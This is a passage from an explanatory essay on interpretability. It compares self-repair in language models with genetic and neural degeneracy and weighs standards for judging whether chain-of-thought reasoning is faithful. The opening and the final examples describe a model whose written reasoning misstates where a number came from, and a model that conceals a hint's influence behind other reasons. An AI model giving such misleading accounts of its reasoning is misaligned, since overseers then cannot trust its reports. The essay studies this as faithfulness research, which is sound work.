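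This chain of thought might well have passed a deletion test. Claude wrote down 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, so changing the written 0.8 would probably have changed the final answer. Even if the answer depended on every written step, the text would still be unfaithful, because it presents 0.8 as the value of a cosine when Claude had derived that number from the answer it was supposed to calculate.

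## How do biologists assign function when parts can replace one another?

Biologists also learn what a part does by removing it, and they have to interpret the results when removal seems to do no harm. According to *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), the first report of an organism compensating for a disabled gene was in 1969, in yeast. Geneticists and neuroscientists have since become much more careful about what they infer when damage causes no visible defect.

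### Different structures with the same function

Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that it occurs throughout biology, from genes to whole populations. One of their examples is the genetic code. Cells read a gene's message three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets specify only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. GCU, GCC, GCA and GCG all specify alanine, so a mutation that changes only the last letter of one of these triplets leaves the protein the same. The immune system is another example, because antibodies with different structures can bind to the same target.

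These examples don't involve repair. The four triplets are alternative spellings, and none of them becomes active when another is missing. Gene knockouts, in which researchers disable a gene, come closer to what happens in GPT-2 small. Mice without a working copy of *Egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels, have no obvious defect, which suggests that other genes can perform its function.

Strictly, redundancy means having identical copies of a part, though many geneticists also use the word for related genes that can replace each other. In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) use "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can perform the same function. They distinguish it from redundancy because such parts may produce different outputs in other contexts, whereas identical copies would not. By this definition, the backup heads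 in GPT-2 small are degenerate, because they can perform much of the name movers' function but don't all attend to the names in the same way.

### Measuring how far parts overlap

Tononi and colleagues turned both ideas into numbers using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. For a part $A$ and an output $O$ it is

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O),$$

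where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a value. For a system $X$ with $n$ parts, redundancy is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O).$$

The sum covers the information each part conveys about the output by itself, and the last term is the information all the parts convey together. If the sum is larger, the difference is information it counts more than once. The $P$ stands for perturbation. Researchers vary the parts at random and observe the output, so the measure reflects the parts' effect on the output rather than a correlation due to an outside cause.

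Degeneracy takes groups of every size into account:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI^P(X^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right].$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all groups of $k$ parts. If every part made a separate contribution, $k$ parts out of $n$ would convey, on average, $k/n$ of the total. Degeneracy is the sum, over all $k$, of the amount by which the actual average exceeds that share.

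As an invented example, suppose a system has four parts, and each part has two switches that control one light each. Flipping a switch turns its light on or off, and switches on different parts can control the same light. If one part flips its switches at random while the others stay still, it fully determines its two lights, which are worth one bit each. The parts could be arranged in three ways:

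| Arrangement | One part | Two parts (average) | Three parts | All four | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: eight lights, two for each part | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies: two lights, shared by every part | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ring: four lights, each shared by two neighbouring parts | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

The ring's redundancy is 4 × 2 − 4 = 4, and its degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3.33 − 2) + (4 − 3) + (4 − 4) = 3.33. It has more degeneracy than the copies but less redundancy. The ring can lose any one part, or two opposite parts, and still control every light. If it loses two neighbours, it can no longer control the light between them.

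The copies also have fairly high degeneracy, so one needs both numbers to tell the arrangements apart. Neither formula measures whether the parts differ in structure. Researchers also vary every part themselves, so the measures describe what a part can do to the output rather than what it was doing before they intervened, and a silent backup could score as highly as the part it backs up.

### A complete knockout can do less harm than a partial one

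*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of disabling the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish. A knockout changes the DNA so that the gene no longer produces a working protein, while a knockdown reduces how much protein the cell makes from the gene without changing the DNA. The main knockdown used a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that keeps the cell from translating the gene's messenger RNA into protein.

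The morpholino reduced the protein by about 80%, and the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects. The knockout fish probably had little or no working protein, yet they looked normal and grew into fertile adults. Fewer than 5% had brain bleeds as larvae.

Rossi and colleagues tested whether the morpholino was simply toxic by injecting it into a mixed group of embryos, a quarter of which should have been knockouts. A toxic morpholino would have harmed the knockouts too, even though they had no working protein to lose. But only 3 of the 32 embryos with damaged vessels were knockouts, instead of the 8 expected if it were toxic. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 was a knockout. A different kind of knockdown, which interferes with copying the gene into RNA, also caused vessel defects.

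They then compared more than 6,000 proteins in normal and knockout embryos, and only Emilin3a differed significantly. It shares an important section with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the knockouts, but the morpholino didn't raise its level. When the researchers injected RNA for either of two emilins along with the morpholino, a significant proportion of the embryos did not develop the circulation defects. The emilins can therefore perform at least some of the missing protein's function, though Rossi and colleagues expect that other genes also help.

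The knockout resembles an ablation in which later components can react, while the knockdown resembles one in which the backups stay frozen. Someone who studied only the knockout fish would have concluded that *egfl7* hardly matters for blood vessels.

### What sets off the compensation

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found that the fish compensate in response to the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, not to the lack of the protein. Many mutant genes still produce messenger RNA, and breaking down these faulty copies leads the cell to increase the activity of genes with similar sequences.

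Several experiments support this. Giving mutants normal RNA for the disabled gene did not stop the compensation. Disabling *upf1*, a gene that cells need to break down faulty RNA, did stop it in the three mutants tested. When the researchers injected normal embryos with RNA designed to break down quickly, related genes became more active even though the embryos had lost no gene function.

El-Brolosy and colleagues also deleted whole genes, or the sections that switch them on, so that the cells made no RNA from them. This gave a third version of the *egfl7* experiment:

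| How researchers disabled *egfl7* | Response of the emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Knockdown | No increase | Severe defects |
| Mutation that leaves faulty RNA | Clear increase | Nearly normal |
| Deletion of the whole gene | Smaller increase | Pronounced defects |

Whether the fish compensate therefore depends on how researchers disable the gene. Ablating a network component has a similar problem, since the amount of self-repair can depend on the value that replaces the component's output. The causes differ, though, because the fish respond to fragments of RNA, while the network responds to the replacement value itself.

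RNA breakdown doesn't explain every case of compensation. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes an exception in a pair of mouse genes. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, reports that compensation can appear in older fish but be absent in younger ones with the same mutation. It also says that side effects of morpholinos often explain why knockdowns and knockouts differ, so a difference alone is not evidence of compensation.

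Biologists also can't assume that a part will take over for another just because it can do the same job. Zebrafish have two related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, fish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. Researchers can prevent the disease by artificially increasing *smyd1a* activity, but the fish don't increase it on their own.

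### Brain regions that can stand in for each other

Neuroscientists link brain regions to tasks mainly by scanning healthy people to see which regions are active during a task, and by examining patients with brain damage to see which tasks they can no longer do. *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) explains why neither method alone can reveal that several regions are each sufficient for the same task.

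Suppose either of two regions, P and Q, is enough to read a word aloud, and both are active in healthy readers. The scan would look the same if reading required both. A patient who has lost only P can still read, so P seems irrelevant. Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between scans and lesion studies, and scanning patients as well as healthy people. Here, researchers could scan patients who read without P, find that Q is active, and then check whether patients who have lost both regions can read.

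According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers had to accept that some tasks, and perhaps all, have no region that is both necessary and sufficient. They had hoped to identify such regions by combining scans with lesion studies. They can still identify sets of regions that are sufficient for a task, and the number of these sets that don't overlap is called the order of degeneracy. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, which simulates brain lesions, treats a deficit that appears only after a particular combination of lesions as a hallmark of degeneracy.

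Healthy people can also differ in how they do the same task. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a brain-imaging study in which people read words aloud. All of them used one area probably involved in recognising words and another probably involved in speaking, but the researchers found four patterns of activity elsewhere in the brain. Readers with different patterns did equally well on a range of reading and verbal tests. An average over all the readers could easily show a pattern that none of them had.

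Patients pose another problem because their brains change after the injury. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein distinguished the direct effects of damage from the whole organism's reaction to it, and *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* explains that the two are hard to separate. If Q is active in a patient who lost P years ago, Q may have taken on the task only after the injury.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

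A small group of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three cell types fire in turn to drive stomach muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in 2004 that model circuits with very different cell and synapse properties can produce similar rhythms. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* illustrates this with two simulated circuits that have the same firing pattern but completely different ion channels and synapses, and adds that recordings from real animals agree.

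Neural circuits can behave similarly even when their parameters differ widely. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a collection of artificial circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

Each circuit has a single set of properties, and those properties vary between circuits, so one part is not taking over from another. Comparing the circuits is more like comparing two separately trained models. They are a counterexample to the Model Assumption described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that identical behaviour implies an identical process. Differences that are invisible in normal operation can still matter under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing seemingly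 identical circuits can reveal how they differ. For instance, injecting current shifts the timing of their rhythms differently.

### What a part does and what it could do

These experiments led biologists to ask separately what a part normally does, how important it is for survival, and what it could do after damage. Each question has its own experiment, and most of these experiments have a rough counterpart in a transformer.

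| Question | Experiment in biology | Closest experiment in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Is the part active normally? | Measure its activity in healthy animals | Record its activation in the intact run |
| What does it contribute when nothing compensates? | Disable it in a way that sets off no compensation | Ablate it with its backups frozen |
| Can the system manage without it? | Knock it out and let the animal develop | Ablate it and let later components react |
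| What responds to the loss? | Look for genes that become more active | Look for components whose contribution grows |
| Can the candidate do the job? | Raise its activity artificially | Switch it on when it is inactive |
| Do the two cover for each other? | Knock out both | Ablate both |

Biologists usually test whether two genes can compensate for each other with a double knockout. If removing either gene does little harm but removing both does a lot, at least one of them can make up for the loss of the other. Like joint ablation, this doesn't reveal which gene performs the function in a healthy animal. El-Brolosy and colleagues used a different kind of double knockout, disabling *upf1* along with the gene of interest. This stopped the compensation, so they didn't need to know every gene that could take part in it. In transformers, self-repair has several causes, and there is no known way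 to block them all at once.

### How far the comparison holds

Compensation benefits living things because harmful mutations arise in every generation, and an animal that can cope with them is more likely to leave offspring. Edelman and Gally consider degeneracy both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it. A language model, by contrast, almost never loses a component during training unless its developers use dropout, so a part that is useful only after damage would bring little benefit. This favours the view that self-repair is a by-product of training.

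The two kinds of compensation also work on different timescales. The zebrafish had to break down RNA, change the activity of other genes and make new proteins while their blood vessels were developing. A backup head responds within a single pass through the network, using weights it already had before the ablation. Its output changes because its input has changed, and it has no means of detecting a fault. Recovering from a stroke or compensating for a lifelong mutation is more like training a damaged model further, so that it can develop new routes. Ablation is more like injecting a current into a nerve circuit and measuring the immediate response.

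Language models are easier to study than animals or patients in one respect. Researchers can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a component, restore it exactly, and hold fixed any other part they suspect of reacting to the removal. Geneticists have to compare different animals, and neuroscientists rarely have a scan from before the patient's injury. A researcher who has only the total effect of removing an attention head could also have measured the direct effect, whereas a neuroscientist may have no way to measure the direct effect of an injury.

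Biologists have extended these ideas to artificial systems, mainly by simulating nerve circuits and brain lesions. *Degeneracy*, a paper on how living systems stay robust and continue to evolve, also recommends degeneracy as a principle for designing engineered systems. This work doesn't show that language models resemble organisms in any detail, but the lessons about interpreting what happens when a part is removed still apply, because they depend only on parts being able to replace each other.

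Rossi and colleagues' test for toxicity also suggests a control for ablation experiments. They advise choosing a morpholino dose that causes no additional defects in animals that already lack the working gene. Researchers ablating a head that copies names could similarly try the same replacement value on prompts that contain no names. If the model's predictions got much worse there too, the replacement would probably be disrupting something other than name copying. This control would be weaker than the one in fish, because a head may do other work on those prompts, whereas the knockout fish had little or no working protein for the morpholino to remove.

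## Can two different accounts of the same computation both be correct?

Researchers can find a pathway in a network and switch it off, but they also have to describe what it computes, and more than one description may fit.

A question about how a model reached its answer can therefore have several correct answers, for two reasons. The model may run several mechanisms, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do when it reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by direct association. Or it may run one mechanism that several descriptions fit equally well. The heuristics and repeating waves that researchers found in models doing addition may be two such descriptions. Only the first case is redundancy, because if we disable one of two mechanisms, the other can still work, whereas disabling a single mechanism makes all its descriptions stop applying. Both cases undermine the idea that there is one true process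 for an explanation to match.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Geiger and colleagues set out a condition for a simple algorithm to count as a correct description of a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both as causal models. The network has a great many variables, its activations, while the algorithm has only a few. Researchers assign each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations, together with a rule that translates those activations into a value of the variable. They can leave some activations unassigned. The algorithm is then an abstraction of the network if

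$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the state of the network after an intervention $i$, and $\tau$ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables. The matching intervention on the algorithm is $\omega(i)$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm's state after it. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

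Their main example is a task with four objects, where the answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Suppose we think that certain neurons store the result for the first pair. We can test this by running the network on B C A A, saving those neurons' activations, and inserting them into a run on A A B C. The network should normally answer "no" to each input, because only one pair matches. But the inserted activations should represent "the first pair doesn't match", and the second pair in A A B C doesn't match either, so the algorithm's answer is now "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", that is good evidence that the neurons store the result for the first pair.

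This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm determines what the result should be. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is something like the graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, though for algorithms rather than written reasoning.

The test can reject an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units. One subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The third unit adds the two numbers. The network outputs half the sum of the three units. For 7 and 3, the units have the values 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7.

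We can describe this network as adding the distance between the two numbers to their sum and halving the result. This description passes Geiger and colleagues' condition for an abstraction. The abstraction they present is that the network checks which number is larger and then outputs that number, but this seems to fail their own condition. To test it, we can save the values of the first two units, 4 and 0, and insert them into a run on 3 and 7. If these units represented "the first number is larger", the output should now be the first number, 3. But the total is still 14, so the network outputs 7.

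Two algorithms can also both pass without conflicting if one merges or ignores steps that the other includes. Cases are harder when two accounts at the same level of detail give different steps.

### Counting the accounts that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting accounts in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different combinations of logic gates can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

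Méloux and colleagues searched the network in two ways. In one, they looked for every circuit that computes XOR when run alone, then for every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions.

| What they counted in the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly alone | 85 |
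| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Candidate algorithms that passed, out of two | 2 |
| Perfect ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations of 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". When several neurons allow choices like this, the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

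The number of accounts also grew with the size of the network. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of accounts from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

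These counts overstate the number of serious rival accounts. Two of the 85 circuits might be separate mechanisms, or they might be the same mechanism with an unnecessary neuron added to one. Méloux and colleagues also count a single algorithm found in two places as two incompatible accounts. Both candidate algorithms passed, which is more troubling than the totals, but this could mean either that the network runs both or that one mechanism fits both descriptions.

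XOR is also a simple task, with only four combinations of inputs (plus some random noise). A language model's behaviour on thousands of different prompts might rule out many more accounts. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show that it doesn't.

### When the translation does the work

In these searches, the translation from activations to logical values was fairly simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be as complicated as necessary, then under certain assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof limits interventions to values that some input could produce. The most important assumptions are that every layer has a different vector for each input, and that some setting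 of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.

The researchers use a translation to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between two runs, and convert the result back into activations. Because each input produces a different activation vector, a complicated enough translation can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that output. In that case the translation itself is running the algorithm, so a match between the network's output and the algorithm's reveals little about the network.

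Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with a version of the two-name task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They trained another neural network to do the translation. When that network had eight layers, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, when the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters and random weights also matched perfectly, though the Pythia models of these sizes fail at the task even after training.

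The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so the results with random models go beyond it. But Sutter and colleagues could not match every algorithm to every network. On the task with four objects, an algorithm that copies the first object reached an accuracy of only about 50%, even with a complicated translation. They think their translation network was too small to do better. The proof shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that training will find it.

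### Clock or pizza?

Sometimes two accounts make different predictions, so an experiment can distinguish between them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They compared the Clock algorithm, which adds the numbers' angles on a circle, with what they call the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle, but finds the point halfway between the two numbers and determines which line through the centre that point lies on.

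A clock face shows why the Pizza algorithm works. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6, though it is closer to the centre. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on the line through 4 and the centre. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

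If $w$ is the angle between successive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ the following logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock algorithm gives the right answer the same logit for every pair of numbers, because $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. On the clock face, the Pizza algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 0.87 for 3 + 5, 0.5 for 2 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much the logit depended on the distance between the two numbers. They also measured whether a small change to one number's vector affected the output in the same way as the same change to the other's, which the Pizza formula implies and the Clock formula generally doesn't.

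| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two numbers' effects (1 means identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Independence from distance (0 means that distance determines the logit) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm that fits better | Pizza | Clock |

With the constant-attention network limited to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Both formulas describe the network at the same level of detail, and the experiment clearly favours the Pizza formula.

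The constant-attention network also ran several copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, each on a circle that arranges the numbers in a different order. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the copies make up for each other's failures. The network therefore has several mechanisms, but they are partly complementary rather than simply spares. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other networks may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

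Later work disputes that these are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, re-examined both published networks. In each, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same filled disc, as expected if the network adds the two points, which the Pizza algorithm is based on. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that the two networks share an algorithm, which combines approximate remainders, though they differ in their details.

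This criticism doesn't undermine the evidence that the constant-attention network uses the Pizza algorithm, but it does raise doubt about the other network. That network's outputs depend much less on the distance between the numbers, which could mean that it uses a second algorithm or a variant of the same one. Measurements alone can't settle which, because the answer depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

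### Ways to choose between accounts

One response to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones. On the two-name task, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But researchers then have to assume how the network stores information, which is part of what they are trying to find out. If the network stores something in a more complicated form, they may wrongly conclude that it isn't there. Linear translations also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so Sutter and colleagues warn that even these may learn part of the task themselves.

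Researchers could also prefer the simplest account. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Preferring simple accounts also encourages researchers to leave out one of two parallel pathways, as Chen and colleagues warned about small circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that whatever an account leaves out has no effect. That would help reveal a missing pathway, but there are usually too many combinations of parts to test them all.

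A third option is to require an account to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This kind of test can catch a translation that has memorised its examples, but the result depends on how different the new inputs are. Their translations did work on new examples that were more like those in training. An account should also predict what the model does, including its failures, rather than what a good general method would do. If a model has memorised that Austin goes with Dallas, a correct account of this shortcut won't explain how it answers questions about other cities. Two accounts that pass these tests may still make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict identical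 results.

The remaining option is to accept several accounts and judge each by its purpose. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute about interchange interventions that may activate normally dormant pathways. Critics argued that the resulting explanations could misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that they were still useful for predicting and controlling the model. Both can be right, since a pathway that works when switched on may be all someone needs to change a model's output, but anyone who wants to know whether the model's stated reasoning produced its answer also has to find out whether the pathway was active in the original run.

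## Which pathway should written reasoning be judged against?

Suppose a model writes that Dallas is in Texas and that the answer is therefore Austin, while a direct association between the two cities also supports "Austin". This text is faithful if written reasoning only has to describe a pathway that operated, but not if it has to describe every pathway that mattered. Researchers can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether its reasoning was faithful. Young notes that different measures of faithfulness have given conflicting results on the same data.

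Many researchers rely on written reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% assume, in their methods or in an argument about safety, that the text reflects the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. But people need different things from the text. A doctor may find a textbook justification useful for checking a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. An engineer who wants to know why the model made a mistake needs the real cause.

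### Every important pathway

Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard with four requirements. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. It calculates that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

The first requirement is causal relevance. If we can replace a step with its logical negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant and shouldn't be there. The second is causal dependence, which means the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the 32 without mentioning the hint, its answer doesn't depend on the stated steps. The third is completeness, which means the text must disclose all the critical causes of the answer. The last is soundness, which means the steps must follow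 the rules of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then contradict this by calling all four requirements jointly necessary. Their first position is right, because if a model reached its answer through a mistake, a faithful account has to include the mistake.

Without soundness, the standard requires written reasoning to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors combine. Its advantage is that readers can learn from what the text leaves out. If an account that meets this standard doesn't mention a hint, the hint wasn't causally important. Weaker standards don't support that conclusion.

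It is difficult to decide what counts as important. Barez and colleagues don't expect the text to match the internal computation part by part, but they give no threshold for leaving something out. A text can describe simultaneous events one after another. For example, "The sum is about 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95" covers two parallel pathways. Barez and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that a single sequential narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways, which would put the standard out of reach for any model with parallel routes. The more serious limits are how much the text can include and whether the model can report its own pathways at all.

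### Does the relevance test reject honest reasoning?

A model with several routes to an answer can fail the causal relevance test even when it has described one of them accurately. Barez and colleagues accept this. They say redundancy explains why removing part of a chain of thought often has little effect, and conclude that those steps violate causal relevance.

They illustrate this with a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12, and still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They attribute the experiment to Lanham and colleagues, whose paper contains neither this experiment nor any test that deletes a single step from the middle of a chain of reasoning. In that paper's opening illustration, the model is asked for 5!, and cutting the chain short changes its answer from 120 to 50. The square-root example is therefore best treated as hypothetical.

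An unchanged answer doesn't show that a written step had no effect, because the model's memory of the answer could have been a backup or a second contributor. The relevance test, which negates the step and checks whether the answer changes, can therefore miss a contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the step adds 2 to the lead of "12" over the best alternative and memory adds 3. If negating the step turns its 2 into −2, the lead falls from 5 to 1 and the model still answers 12. The step would count as irrelevant under the test, even though it supplied 40% of the original lead.

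Measuring the model's confidence helps. *LIFT* (2025) scores step $i$ by removing it and everything after it:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1$ to $r_n$ the steps. A low score suggests that the question and earlier steps had already determined the answer. The score can detect a contribution that doesn't change the answer, but it becomes less sensitive as the answer's probability approaches 1. If there are only two possible answers and their logits differ by 4, halving the difference lowers the log-probability of the leading answer by 0.11. If they differ by 12, halving the difference lowers it by only 0.002. Measuring the logit difference directly would show a 50% drop in both cases.

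Barez and colleagues point out that editing a chain of thought can also make a step look more important than it was. The edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason rather than because the step mattered. It would be better to require that each step made a measurable contribution in the original run, whether or not the model could have reached the same answer without it.

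### One pathway or the largest one

Barez and colleagues also define a looser standard, called a causal chain of thought. Each written step must correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the final answer, but the text may leave out other pathways. They don't consider such a chain fully faithful, though it is better than one padded with steps that had no effect. It is also a realistic target because researchers could confirm it by testing the written steps, without first finding every other pathway.

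An explanation can describe a real pathway and still mislead. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income and postcode, but mentions only the income. If income made any difference, the explanation describes a real pathway, but a reader checking for discrimination would draw the wrong conclusion.

One could instead require written reasoning to report the pathway that contributed most. This suits short explanations, because people who ask for a reason usually want the main one. It also prevents a model from mentioning only something trivial. Lanham and colleagues cite an earlier Shapley-value analysis in which certain tokens in a chain of thought mattered much more than others, which is some evidence that ranking pathways by contribution could be meaningful.

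The pathway that contributes most to an answer may not be the one that decided it. Suppose the evidence in a question gives option A a score of 3 and option B a score of 4, and a hint adds 2 to A. The model chooses A by 5 to 4. The evidence contributed more to A than the hint did, but without the hint the model would have chosen B. Complementary pathways cause a different problem. When one pathway supplies an answer's rough size and another supplies its last digit, the answer needs both, so neither is the main reason for it.

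### What operated and what was in reserve

The phrase "causally important" leaves open whether an account must include a backup that stayed inactive. One answer is to include everything that operated in the run and leave out backups that didn't. This fits the ordinary meaning of asking how a model reached its answer, which is a question about what happened. Halpern's modified definition of causation also supports it. If Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's throw isn't a cause of the bottle breaking.

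In practice, a backup may contribute a little even while the main components are working. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small made a small direct contribution before researchers removed the main ones, so a threshold would be needed here too. Researchers would also need access to the model's internals.

Written reasoning could instead be judged on whether it describes what the answer would depend on under a range of interventions, including the backup pathways that would take over. Readers would then know what to expect if something changed. Tests that remove written reasoning come close to using this standard, because they measure whether the model can still reach the answer by any route.

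Such an account would be long and rather strange, because it would have to describe computations that never took place. It would have to cover, for example, how the model would have relied on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin if it hadn't identified Texas. The list of possible interventions also has no natural end, so someone would have to choose which ones matter. Prompts that people might really write seem a better choice than every possible combination of disabled attention heads.

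### Choosing a level of description

Anthropic questions whether we should expect English words to convey every nuance of a neural network's decision, and Barez and colleagues don't expect them to. They define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation, and cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that an idealised model can be enough for understanding. By this standard, an explanation can leave some things out, but it must be correct at a stated level of detail. It can also be tested, because it specifies which steps the network should have.

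Someone could choose a level so coarse that almost any account would pass. "The model added the numbers" is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, but it would also be true of a model that carries digits. The level has to be fine enough to separate the explanations the reader wants to choose between, and researchers should set it before they run the test.

A final option is to judge written reasoning against the model's behaviour, without making any claim about its internals. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a chain of thought as faithful if it explains how the model's behaviour differs between the original prompt and an altered one. Anyone with access to the model can test this, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Pres and colleagues also construct the altered prompt from factors described as decisive in the chain, so their version of the test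 could miss a factor that isn't in the chain.

### Five cases

The table applies these standards to five accounts. The first, for the backup heads, is that the name movers in GPT-2 small copied the name that occurs only once. The second is Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. The third, for Dallas, is that the model went through Texas, with the direct association also active. In the fourth, a model writes out correct steps for an easy question it could have answered from memory. In the fifth, a hint changed the model's answer, but the model gave only other reasons for it.

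| The account must describe | Backup heads | 36 + 59 | Dallas | Easy question | Hidden hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every important pathway | Unclear whether backups count | Fails | Fails if the association was important | Fails if memory contributed | Fails |
| The largest contribution | Passes | Fails | Passes if the Texas step was larger | Passes if the text contributed more than memory | Passes if the stated grounds contributed more than the hint |
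| Any pathway that operated | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if the answer used the text | Passes if the stated grounds contributed |
| All that operated in this run | Passes if small contributions don't count | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the text was used and memory stayed in reserve | Fails |
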